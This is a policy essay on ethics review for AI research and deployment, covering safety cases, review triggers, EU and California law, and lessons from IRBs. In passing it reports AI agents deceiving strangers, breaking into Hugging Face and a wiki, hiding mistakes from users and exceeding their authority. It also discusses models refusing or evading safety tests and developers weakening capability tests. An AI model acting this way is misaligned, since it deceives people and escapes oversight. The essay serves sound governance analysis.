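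OpenAI already has part of such a system. Help Net Security reported that the company expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. According to Business Today, when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new safeguards, an alert came more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had broken into Hugging Face. But detecting an attack that has already happened is easier than detecting a new one, and OpenAI's employees are less independent than a trial's monitoring board.

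Boards could also learn from one another's failures. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing regular reports of unexpected model behavior, much as drug companies report bad reactions to their medicines. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes the first six cases, including models that hid mistakes from users. OpenAI chooses which cases to disclose, and it cautioned that the reports don't show how common such behavior is. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident.

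### Approval in stages

A committee can also approve a small part of the work and wait for the results before approving the rest. For AISI's evaluation, it could first have allowed a few runs on a closed network with copies of the websites the agents needed. If those went well, it could have allowed supervised connections to a short list of real sites. Only then would it have considered wider access. If an agent had tried to deceive a simulated maintainer, the institute would have been warned without involving a real maintainer.

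This approach requires the early stages to resemble the later ones. A model may behave differently once it has more time, better tools or real people to contact, so good results on a closed network would support only a cautious next step. The UK government has warned that new risks can appear during development and deployment. Companies' policies typically provide for evaluations during training and before and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

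Approval should also lapse when the model changes substantially, even if the plan for using it stays the same. A newer model may behave worse than its predecessor. The canceled GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the model before it on tests of honesty and of staying within its authority, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI would have missed this if it had relied on its approval of the earlier model. Review before release can therefore catch unexpected behavior if reviewers test the model that is about to be released.

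Small updates could go without a new review, but AISI's experience suggests that a marked improvement in hacking ability should require one, even if the developer hasn't changed the test.

### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case would require the developer to explain why the evidence supports its conclusion. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts:

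- **Objectives** define what counts as safe enough.
- **Arguments** explain why the system meets the objectives.
- **Evidence** supports the arguments, for example with test results.
- **Scope** sets out the conditions under which the conclusion holds.

The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case. Buhl and colleagues give an example in which the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need about 30 million years without such an event to show this from experience alone. The developer therefore has to offer other evidence, such as evidence that the model lacks a skill needed to cause the event or that several separate barriers would all have to fail first.

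The scope helps when a model changes. In the same example, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, plus a limited amount of further training. Once the model exceeds that allowance, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for safety cases during training also includes internal checks. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, and the training team would have to respond. Each senior leader reviewing the case could veto the run. If someone later found a problem that undermined the case, such as a new security weakness, the company would immediately begin pausing every affected run.

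That last provision addresses AISI's mistake most directly, because permission would end once the assumptions behind it no longer held. But The Indian Express noted that the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use. They would not have applied to the employees' use of OpenAI's long-running model. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases, and its reviews between stages also covered internal use.

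### Doubts about safety cases

Some industrial safety specialists think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that engineers traditionally begin a safety case at the start of development and update it until they retire the system. Many proposals for AI instead justify a finished model by showing that tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made while designing it, and test flights without a crash would not be enough to show that it is safe. OpenAI's plan partly answers this criticism because it applies during training, but by then the company has made many decisions about the model's design and data.

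Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already wanted to do. They discuss a related objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. A team that has to argue for safety may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a good safety case should involve collecting evidence about risk throughout development. OpenAI's dissent report would also help, if its author had enough time and access to find real problems.

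OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Those industries have long used safety cases, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics have argued that safety cases can give false assurance because they are difficult to write and review well.

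Outsiders could test some of the claims. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research's four-month assessment of OpenAI will cover, for example, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers. Such testing is more useful than checking that the company has completed a form, but Apollo can't examine every claim in four months.

Documents also help only if managers are willing to act on them. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and argued that the industry needed to look beyond rules and laws to its culture. The two employees who warned about monitoring had already put their concerns in writing. A formal dissent would be harder to ignore than an email, especially if the directors received it too, but executives in a hurry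 could still decide it wasn't serious enough to delay a model.

Developers could make safety cases easier to judge by including testable predictions. Before a training run, a developer could record which tasks it expected the model to manage, how often it expected serious alerts and what result would make it stop. An outside reviewer could then compare the predictions with the results. If a developer had repeatedly underestimated its models, the reviewer would have good reason to demand wider safety margins before approving the next run.

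## Which AI activities should trigger review?

Safety cases and staged approval protect people only if a rule requires someone to submit the work for review. A trigger that is too narrow lets dangerous projects go ahead without review, while one that is too broad overloads reviewers with harmless projects.

California's law on frontier models suggests criteria for judging possible triggers. According to the entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, a state department must reassess the law's definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before they start that the law covers them, how hard this is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

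### Subjects, emotions and numbers of users

Traditionally, research needs ethics review if it involves human subjects. This criterion covers studies that question people or change what they experience, but not work that endangers only bystanders. It also covers harmless questionnaires unless a rule exempts them. An organization can avoid review by describing an experiment as product improvement, or by leaving the data collection to a partner that the rules don't bind.

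A rule could instead require review of work that deceives people or influences their emotions. This would cover covert bots and many companion chatbots, but also meditation apps, and it would miss a program that mistakenly recommends the wrong dose of a drug. A company could avoid a trigger based on intent by stating a different aim, and it may not know in advance whether a trigger based on likely effects applies to its work.

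The number of users is easier to establish. But a threshold of one million would require review of a new font on a popular website but not of an untested chatbot in a crisis clinic with 200 patients. A company could also avoid review by releasing a product to 900,000 people at a time, unless the rule counted the total across releases.

### Computing power

The EU's AI Act and California's law both use the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and California's is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. For an ordinary language model, a common estimate of the total is

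*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross this threshold. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

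Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that these duties cover development as well as release. A voluntary code of practice adds that developers should continue only if the systemic risks are acceptable, but developers make that judgment themselves.

In California, a developer above the threshold must publish a report on a new model by the time it releases the model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The public has no right to see these summaries.

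Neither law requires developers to get permission before training a model. The EU law is closer to prospective review because the Commission may learn about a model before training ends and can later demand changes.

Computing power does well on California's three questions. A developer has to plan it in advance, the calculation is fairly simple, and outsiders can make a rough check from the chips and electricity used. However, it measures danger only indirectly. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 10²⁵ in just over two years, so a model with a dangerous ability could fall below both thresholds. A large model would still trigger review even if it turned out to be mediocre.

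Developers can also stop just short of the threshold, or train a small model on text written by a large one. The EU law's explanatory recitals count the computing used to produce such text. California's definition counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention the computing used to produce training text.

Anthropic has proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. This would exempt small laboratories, but it would also exempt a start-up that spent $900 million a year on AI research and had no revenue, whatever it built. Anthropic expects the rules to eventually be based on capabilities instead of computing power.

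### Dangerous capabilities

A trigger based on what a model can do tracks the danger more closely. For example, a rule could require review once a model can break into a well-defended network. Such a trigger would miss abilities that nobody had tested, and it could catch a model that only repeats textbook information. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form.

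The result of a capability test also depends on how hard the testers try. If a model completes an attack in 5% of attempts, a developer that allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 5%. An attacker who can make 50 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Companies usually want their models to score well, but a capability trigger gives them a reason to want a low score, and a developer that wanted to avoid review could run a short test with poor tools.

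Timing is the other difficulty, since nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested ways around this. In November 2026 he called for mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that he wanted the law to block training or deployment at certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved too.

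### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI made a similar proposal on the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI thinks the test for the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

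The thresholds would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI usually reports its logarithm:

*L* = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at its first prediction in a test text, and so on for *n* tokens. A lower *L* means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A more recent model, which scored about 0.76, began producing important results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

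Pachocki expects further major capabilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. His proposal is attractive because a perplexity threshold doesn't require anyone to predict which dangerous skill will appear. A developer could also give reviewers a forecast of the score before a training run, since OpenAI predicted GPT-4's score from much smaller models.

But perplexity measures only the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later training, including training models to reason at length. A perplexity trigger would have missed that progress, and a developer could avoid review by ending the first stage just before the threshold and spending more on the later ones.

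Scores also depend on the test text and on how a model divides words into tokens. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for one of its models only because it used the same method of dividing words and had OpenAI's permission to use its test text. Companies with different methods would need another measure.

OpenAI's November posts don't give a number for the first threshold, name anyone to check the safeguards or set a penalty for crossing the threshold without them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) pointed out that rivals would have to agree to the same measurements and restrictions. Sam Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). An earlier OpenAI framework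 had much the same weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* found that it left policymakers to do most of the work of defining thresholds and creating assessors.

### Open access, missing safeguards and harmful training

Access to the open internet or other real systems is a simpler trigger, because a reviewer can check it in the plan without estimating how capable the model is. It would have caught the AI Security Institute's evaluation, in which agents deceived strangers. But many everyday assistants search the web, so the trigger would catch much routine work unless it covered only models that can send messages or change something outside a closed test environment. It would also miss agents that escape a network their developer believes is closed, and a developer could avoid it by connecting a model to an "internal" server that forwards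 requests to the internet.

Reviewers could also look at any work done with a model's safeguards switched off. Safety testers routinely switch them off, so this trigger would catch many useful and harmless tests. It would miss work on models early in training, which may not have safeguards yet. It would also miss researchers who leave the safeguards on but use prompts to get around them, as the Reddit researchers apparently tried to do.

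The last candidate is deliberately training a model to behave harmfully. For example, safety researchers may train a model to lie or sabotage its work to test whether their monitoring would detect it. Review could stop them from giving such a model internet access or publishing it carelessly. But this trigger would miss unintended harmful behavior, which was the problem in most of the incidents of summer 2026. It would also cover a tiny model trained to insert a wrong word whenever a certain phrase appeared. A team could avoid review by describing its training examples as ordinary test data. The trigger would then delay honest safety researchers but not careless product developers.

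### The AI Act's exclusion of research

US ethics rules apply to research and mostly don't cover ordinary product work, while the EU's AI Act regulates products and excludes much research. A company might therefore want to classify the same project as product development in the US and scientific research in the EU to avoid both sets of rules.

The EU AI Act contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but it doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. Recital 25 (reproduced by AI Act Explorer) adds that all research should follow recognized ethical standards, but it doesn't create a committee to check this.

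If a university builds a translation model only to study how languages change, its work should be excluded from the EU AI Act. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that a demonstration of the model on the university's website may still count as an AI system under the Act. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that when a hospital tests a diagnostic tool, technical checks unrelated to the tool's clinical purpose may remain excluded, while other tests in the clinic could count as real-world testing. It also describes possible ways to get around the rules, such as deploying a system abroad or adding live data to a simulation.

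The hardest case is a frontier model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, argues that the EU AI Act probably covers internal deployment, because it defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". On this reading, a company whose lawyers and programmers in Paris used an unreleased model couldn't rely on the Act's research exclusion, though a model built and used solely for scientific experiments could still be exempt. Pistillo acknowledges that the question remains open. An ethics scheme could avoid this uncertainty by naming internal deployment in its rules, as California's law does.

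### Seven cases

The table applies the triggers to seven plans, as a reviewer would see them before the work began. It ignores who is paying and assumes thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and one million users. The cases are:

- the covert Reddit experiment;
- a test of a warmer tone on half of a chatbot's ten million users;
- a hospital's trial of an untested AI tool with a random half of its doctors;
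- a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations on an isolated network;
- a hacking evaluation of a finished model known to be good at hacking, with open internet access and no filters;
- a small model trained to lie, on an isolated computer; and
- a dataset of public web pages, including personal blogs.

| Trigger | Reddit | Tone test | Hospital | Training run | Hacking evaluation | Lying model | Dataset |
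|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human subject | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Deception or emotional influence | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No | No | No |
| Computing power | No | Unclear | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dangerous capability | Unclear | No | No | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Open internet or real systems | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Safeguards off | Unclear | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
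| Harmful training | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Number of users | Unclear | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

It is unclear whether three of the triggers cover the tone test. The company may call the test product improvement and deny trying to change anyone's mood. The computing-power trigger is unclear because California adds the computing power used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training, so a model already above the threshold stays above it even after fine-tuning that uses very little. The company would have to publish a new report only if the change was "substantial", and it describes how it decides that in its own safety framework.

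The Reddit experiment might count as using a dangerous capability, since the bots were persuasive. But a trigger copied from California's definition of catastrophic risk would probably not cover it, because that definition focuses on weapons, serious crimes by AI and loss of control. It is also unclear how many users to count, because the bots replied to only a small share of the forum's members.

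For the training run, it is unclear whether the model will have a dangerous capability, because it doesn't exist yet. The plan for the hacking evaluation involves no human subjects and no deception, so the answers on both are "no", even though the agents in the real evaluation lied to people. Only the triggers that concern the model and its working conditions would have brought the plan to a committee.

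The lying model deceives nobody outside the laboratory, so it doesn't meet the deception trigger. That would change if the researchers connected it to a forum.

None of the triggers applies to the dataset, because the bloggers are neither users nor, under US rules, human subjects. That might change if the dataset contained leaked medical records. Adding a question about personal information, as in China's rules, would make the dataset trigger review.

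### Review for the sake of AI systems

All of these triggers are meant to protect people. Some people have also proposed a review board to protect AI systems themselves during experiments. Jordan's committee for AI, with a member who speaks for the systems, had some of the same purpose, but the newer proposal follows the IRB more closely. Before an experiment that might distress a model, researchers would explain it to the model and ask for its consent. They would watch for signs of distress during the experiment and tell the model afterward about any deception.

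Supporters give two main reasons. The first is that future AI systems might be able to suffer, and an experimenter can put a model through the same frightening scenario thousands of times. The second is that treating models honestly might also be useful to people, because developers may one day want to offer a model with harmful goals something in return for its cooperation. If researchers have often made such offers as tests and never kept them, the model has little reason to believe a real one.

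The most basic objection is that nobody knows whether a model can be harmed, and there is no known way to find out by asking it. Companies train models on human writing, so a model can describe pain whether or not it feels any. Even if models can suffer, they may spend far more time working for customers than taking part in experiments, in which case it would be strange to begin by reviewing experiments.

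Requiring a model's consent could also damage safety research. A model disposed to hide dangerous behavior could refuse the tests most likely to reveal it. One suggested compromise is to let a model refuse a small share of experiments, such as 1%. But if researchers planned 10,000 experiments, the model could refuse 100, which might be enough to avoid every test that would expose the behavior.

Researchers would also find it difficult to give up deception, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. A narrower rule would forbid false offers of a deal but allow invented scenarios. This would hinder research little and could be worth adopting even for people who doubt that models have feelings. Review by a full committee would be hard to justify on present evidence, particularly if it delayed work that protects people.

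### One trigger or a short form?

With a single trigger, developers know whether their work needs review, and a regulator needs to check only one fact. Computing power is the best trigger, although developers would have a strong reason to stay just below the threshold.

But in the table, no trigger gives a clear "yes" in more than two of the seven cases. A short screening form could catch all seven by asking:

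- Will you study people, or change what they see or how someone treats them, and measure the result?
- Will you change a service that more than a million people use?
- Will you train a model above the computing threshold, or use one with a known dangerous capability?
- Will a model be able to act outside a closed test environment, or will you switch off its safeguards?
- Will you train a model to behave harmfully on purpose?
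- Will you collect or use information about identifiable people?

These questions are mostly about what the team will do, because teams can answer those more reliably than questions about what might go wrong. The first question also doesn't require that the work aim to produce generalizable knowledge, so a company couldn't avoid review by promising not to publish.

The form's main drawback is false alarms. If each of the six questions wrongly flagged 5% of harmless projects, and the errors were independent, about 26% of harmless projects would get at least one "yes" (1 − 0.95⁶). A "yes" should therefore send the project to someone who can quickly clear it, not automatically to a full committee. Teams might also answer carelessly or dishonestly, so an outsider would need to check a sample of the forms with only "no" answers.

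The two approaches can work together. A law could require developers to notify a national board of every training run above a fixed computing threshold, while universities and companies use the form for everything else, including the tone test and the hospital trial.

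## How can review be kept proportionate to the risk?

A screening form only determines which projects are reviewed. The review itself might take an afternoon or most of a year, and IRBs have often been criticized for spending too much time on low-risk studies. People designing review for AI can learn from the IRBs' record, which contains a lot of evidence that review delays research but very little about whether it protects people.

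### Delay and inconsistent decisions

Fourteen committees considered the same quality-improvement study. Twelve approved it through expedited review, while two took it to a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent. According to *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, researchers spent an average of 45 days preparing and submitting the application, possibly because the rules were unclear, and approval then took an average of 14 days. Setting deadlines only for reviewers would not address most of that delay.

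Delays are worst when several committees review one project. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on research imposed by institutional review boards*, identified multicenter research as the exception, where review was likely to be burdensome. *Ethics review as a component of institutional approval* describes a Canadian study that only collected anonymized data from hospital charts. The study needed approval at 16 sites and faced significant delays, although ten of the boards had only minor comments.

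### Who gets blamed?

A committee may face an investigation or a lawsuit if it approves a harmful study, but usually only a complaint from the researcher if it delays a useful one. If a new treatment would save 100 lives a year, a 60-day delay would lead to about 16 deaths, though nobody could identify which deaths the delay had caused.

This gives committees a reason to worry about remote dangers. In 2009 the biologist Rob Knight wanted to rub a cotton swab on one person's skin or mouth and then on another's, to see how bacteria spread. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, his IRB feared this could give people AIDS and wouldn't accept his explanation that it couldn't.

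In *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, Pearce (2026) argues that delays by IRBs cause more deaths than the boards prevent. He cites a large study in which the median time from a kickoff call to a central committee's approval was 216 days. But that period presumably includes time researchers spent preparing, and Pearce acknowledges that IRBs are only one cause of delay in a larger regulatory system. His figures support faster review more strongly than they support his claim about the total number of deaths.

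If a company discovered that making its chatbot warmer was causing 1,000 extra crises a month, waiting two weeks for permission to restore the old tone would allow nearly 500 more. Companies should be able to reverse a harmful change immediately and report it afterward, just as IRB rules let researchers remove an immediate hazard without waiting for approval.

### Ethics creep

In *Ethics Creep*, Haggerty (2004) described another problem he saw while serving on a Canadian ethics board. Review was spreading to new activities and institutions, and its rules for activities it already covered were becoming more detailed. He pointed out that journalists could gather the same information without ethics review. He also warned that following the rules could become detached from acting ethically.

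British researchers could once skip committee review if their project raised no significant ethical issues. A later framework closed that route, according to *Creeping Ethical Regulation and the Strangling of Research*. Researchers had been judging their own projects, which was a good reason to close it, but the change also sent harmless projects to committees.

An AI review scheme could grow in the same way. After each incident, someone would suggest adding a question to the form, and nobody would want to be responsible for removing one.

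### What defenders of IRBs say

Schechter (2017), who served on the IRBs of two institutions for a total of 21 years, agreed in *Clyde Schechter defends IRBs (from the comments)* that IRBs sometimes do ridiculous things. But he said that a small minority of researchers kept submitting obviously dangerous plans or misleading consent forms. In his experience, most delays came from unclear applications. His department encouraged junior researchers to show their plans to a colleague on the IRB first, and the revised plans often went through without delay.

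Changes like these don't appear in a count of refusals. Neither do dangerous studies that researchers never propose because they know a committee would object. A committee that refuses almost nothing may therefore still be preventing harm.

But review can also deter good research. Wynn writes in *Ethics review and self-censorship* that some researchers change or abandon their projects because they expect trouble or can't face the paperwork. In more than five years on a committee, she found it exceptionally rare for a project to remain unapproved after one or two rounds of discussion, so some of these researchers may be giving up unnecessarily.

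An earlier survey of 315 ethnographers, who study people by observing and talking to them, also had mixed results. Wynn (2011), in *Ethnographers’ Experiences of Institutional Ethics Oversight*, found that 56% thought ethics review generally protected participants. But committees had asked a fifth of the ethnographers for major changes to their latest project. Of that group, only 8% thought the changes would protect participants, and 32% thought they would harm them. One researcher wanted verbal consent from migrant women who associated contracts with exploitation, but the committee's chair insisted that the women had a right to a signed form. People with strong feelings about committees may have been more likely to answer the survey.

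### Does review protect people?

Nobody has shown convincingly how much harm ethics review prevents. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies of ethics review, none of which was a controlled trial. About three-quarters examined administrative processes, and only seven studied research participants.

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reported that the two US agencies overseeing IRBs had not assessed how well the boards protected people, partly because there were no validated measures. The agencies later consulted experts about possible measures but did not adopt any new ones.

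Secrecy about refused experiments makes it harder to keep review proportionate to the risk. A contributor to a discussion published by Astral Codex Ten pointed out that there is no national database of refusals, so neither the public nor other IRBs can judge whether they were right.

Review may still be useful, but given this lack of evidence, an AI scheme should collect its own from the start, for example by sending reviewers invented plans with known faults and counting how many of the faults they find.

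### Reforms that have been tried

The revised US rules exempted more low-risk studies, including some brief, harmless behavioral experiments on adults who agree to take part. They also ended routine yearly review for most low-risk studies. The government considered an online tool that would have used researchers' answers to decide whether a study was exempt, but left it out of the final rule. It is hard to find good evidence of how much time the new exemptions saved.

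The rules also require most federally funded studies at several sites to use a single IRB. NIH introduced this requirement in 2018, and the Common Rule followed two years later. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop where people from 47 organizations said that many institutions still carried out unnecessarily detailed reviews of their own. Institutions remain responsible for safety at their sites, so they are reluctant to rely completely on someone else's committee. For low-risk studies, which most institutions can approve in under two weeks, arranging a single review often takes more work than getting separate approvals.

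Experience may help. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* reports that research teams in one trial network handled the process measurably better if they had been through it before. But many researchers and institutions remained confused about its purpose.

Britain has a fast route called proportionate review for health studies that raise no material ethical issues. A small subcommittee aims to decide in about three weeks, while a full committee can take up to 60 days. The subcommittee can send difficult studies to a full committee. To check whether studies are being sorted accurately, full committees could also review a random sample of the fast-tracked ones.

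The clearest improvement came from Real-Time IRB, a project that cut the average review time from 63 days to 18.8, according to Pearce. It aimed to settle problems immediately instead of through rounds of correspondence. An AI committee could do the same by having the leader of the project under review available during the meeting.

### A three-tier system for AI

These lessons suggest sorting projects with the short form and reserving the full committee for the few that need it.

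| Tier | Projects | Who reviews them | Time limit | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every answer on the form is "no" | A screener, who checks the form | 1 day | Start, or move to tier 2 |
| 2 | At least one answer is "yes" | One trained person from outside the project team | 5 more days | Start, start with conditions, or move to tier 3 |
| 3 | The tier 2 reviewer thinks the project could do serious harm | Five people, including some from outside the organization | 30 more days | Approve, require changes or refuse |

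If a tier 2 reviewer misses the deadline, the project could go ahead, because otherwise a slow office could stop harmless work without giving a reason. If a tier 3 committee misses the deadline, the project should go to another committee rather than proceed without approval, and the missed deadline should appear in the first committee's public record.

When several organizations are involved, one committee should make the decision. The others could raise specific local problems, such as a conflict with their country's law, before the same deadline. This would let them meet their own responsibilities without repeating the whole review.

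Reviewers would have to give written reasons for refusing a project or imposing conditions, and the team could appeal to a different committee. The AAUP, an association of US university professors, knew of no institution with a formal process for appealing IRB decisions. It described an IRB that told a linguist to have members of a preliterate tribe read and sign a consent form. An appeal panel could quickly have corrected that mistake. But an AI company's appeals should not go to an executive who wants to launch the product.

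Committees should publish their decisions, including refusals, with sensitive details removed. Other committees could then follow a decision or explain why they disagree with it.

Each question on the form should expire after, say, three years unless the record gives a reason to keep it. This would slow ethics creep, but a question that has never identified a problem may still be useful because it deters bad projects or concerns a rare disaster. For less serious risks, a regulator could drop the question for a random half of projects and compare how often the two groups cause harm. For the most serious risks, the regulator should keep the question if experts can explain how the harm could happen.

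### What would 1,000 projects cost?

Suppose an organization plans 1,000 AI projects a year, of which 50 could do serious harm. A full committee review takes five people four hours each, or 20 person-hours, and delays the project by 30 days. A tier 2 review takes two hours, and checking a form takes 15 minutes.

Suppose that in the tiered system, all 50 risky projects and 250 harmless ones get at least one "yes", a false-alarm rate of about 26%. The tier 2 reviewers send the 50 risky projects to the committee, along with 50 harmless ones they are unsure about. Auditors also spend two hours on each of a random tenth of the tier 1 projects.

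The forms take 250 hours, tier 2 takes 600, the committee takes 2,000 and the audits take 140, for a total of 2,990. The last column of the table shows what happens if the form misses one risky project in ten.

| | Committee reviews everything | Tiered system | Tiered system that misses one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hours | 20,000 | 2,990 | 2,880 |
| Average wait | 30 days | 5.5 days | 5.3 days |
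| Risky projects the committee sees | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Harmful projects prevented, if the committee stops or fixes 80% of those it sees | 40 | 40 | 36 |

The tiered system takes about 15% of the time universal review takes, and 700 projects can start after one day. The 100 projects that go to the committee wait slightly longer than under universal review, because they go through the other stages first.

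If the form misses one risky project in ten, review takes slightly fewer hours and causes slightly less delay. An organization that measured only these might therefore think its screening had improved. It needs the audits to find out what the form is missing.

Universal review would prevent four more harmful projects a year, but would take about 4,300 extra hours for each one prevented. That might be worthwhile if a single failure could kill many people, but having a second person screen the 705 tier 1 forms would take only about 176 hours. If that person caught nine in ten of the missed projects, only one risky project would escape review every two years. This works only if the second screener can notice what the first overlooked, and both could miss a danger that the form leaves out.

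The comparison also assumes that a committee reads its thousandth plan as carefully as its hundredth. If the heavier workload cut its success rate from 80% to below 72%, universal review would prevent fewer harmful projects than the tiered system with imperfect screening.

### Could AI help the reviewers?

*Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting language models to the work of individual IRBs. Developers would train a model further on texts about ethics review and connect it to the IRB's policies and past decisions. The model could check an application for missing documents and contradictions, suggest ethical problems and find similar cases. People would still make the difficult judgments and final decisions.

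The idea is attractive because many committees have no searchable record of their past decisions. A committee could use the model to find three similar projects, then explain why it was treating a new one differently. A researcher could also use the model before submitting a plan, much as Schechter's colleagues consulted him.

There isn't yet much evidence that AI tools improve ethics review. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an early study that gave seven cases to four language models. Every model found several ethical issues in each case, but there were key omissions. The American Dental Association's *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI* describes another study, which tested three AI platforms on ten cases. The study found the platforms effective at identifying problems such as conflicts of interest, but the Association's summary gives no error rates, and the investigators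 still wanted people to check the output. Neither study shows that a committee using such a tool would protect people better.

A high rate of agreement with human reviewers wouldn't show this either. In the worked example, 95% of projects are harmless, so a tool that approved everything would be right 95% of the time and miss every risky project. A better test would count how many hidden faults the tool found in a set of plans. Researchers could also submit the same plan in different words to see whether the tool gave the same answer. Consistent answers could still be wrong, especially if the tool had learned from a committee's past mistakes.

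The main danger is that reviewers stop thinking for themselves. Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that committee members may engage less with a project's ethics if they believe the AI has already done the hard part. Overworked members could accept whatever it recommends. To reduce this risk, reviewers could record their own view before seeing the tool's answer. The tool should be able to move a project to a higher tier but not to a lower one. Otherwise, applicants could keep rewriting their forms, perhaps with the help of a similar model, until the tool lowered the tier.

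### Would this slow down safety research?

Some research meant to make AI safer is among the work that most needs review. Before the UK AI Security Institute ran its hacking evaluation, even one reviewer might have helped by asking whether the institute's earlier judgment about internet access still applied. A five-day delay would have been minor compared with the attempts to deceive strangers that it could have prevented.

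Repeated delays could do more damage. Suppose a safety team trains small models to lie on an isolated computer and runs 40 experiments a year, each depending on the last. If each experiment waited six days for the first two tiers of review, the team would lose 240 days. The team should instead be able to get one approval for the whole series, within stated limits on the models' size, network access and contact with people outside the team.

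The Reddit researchers used a similar arrangement to change their experiment without consulting the committee again. The approval should therefore list changes that automatically end it, such as connecting a model to the internet. The team could vary its training examples freely but would need new approval for the connection, even if it thought the change was unimportant.

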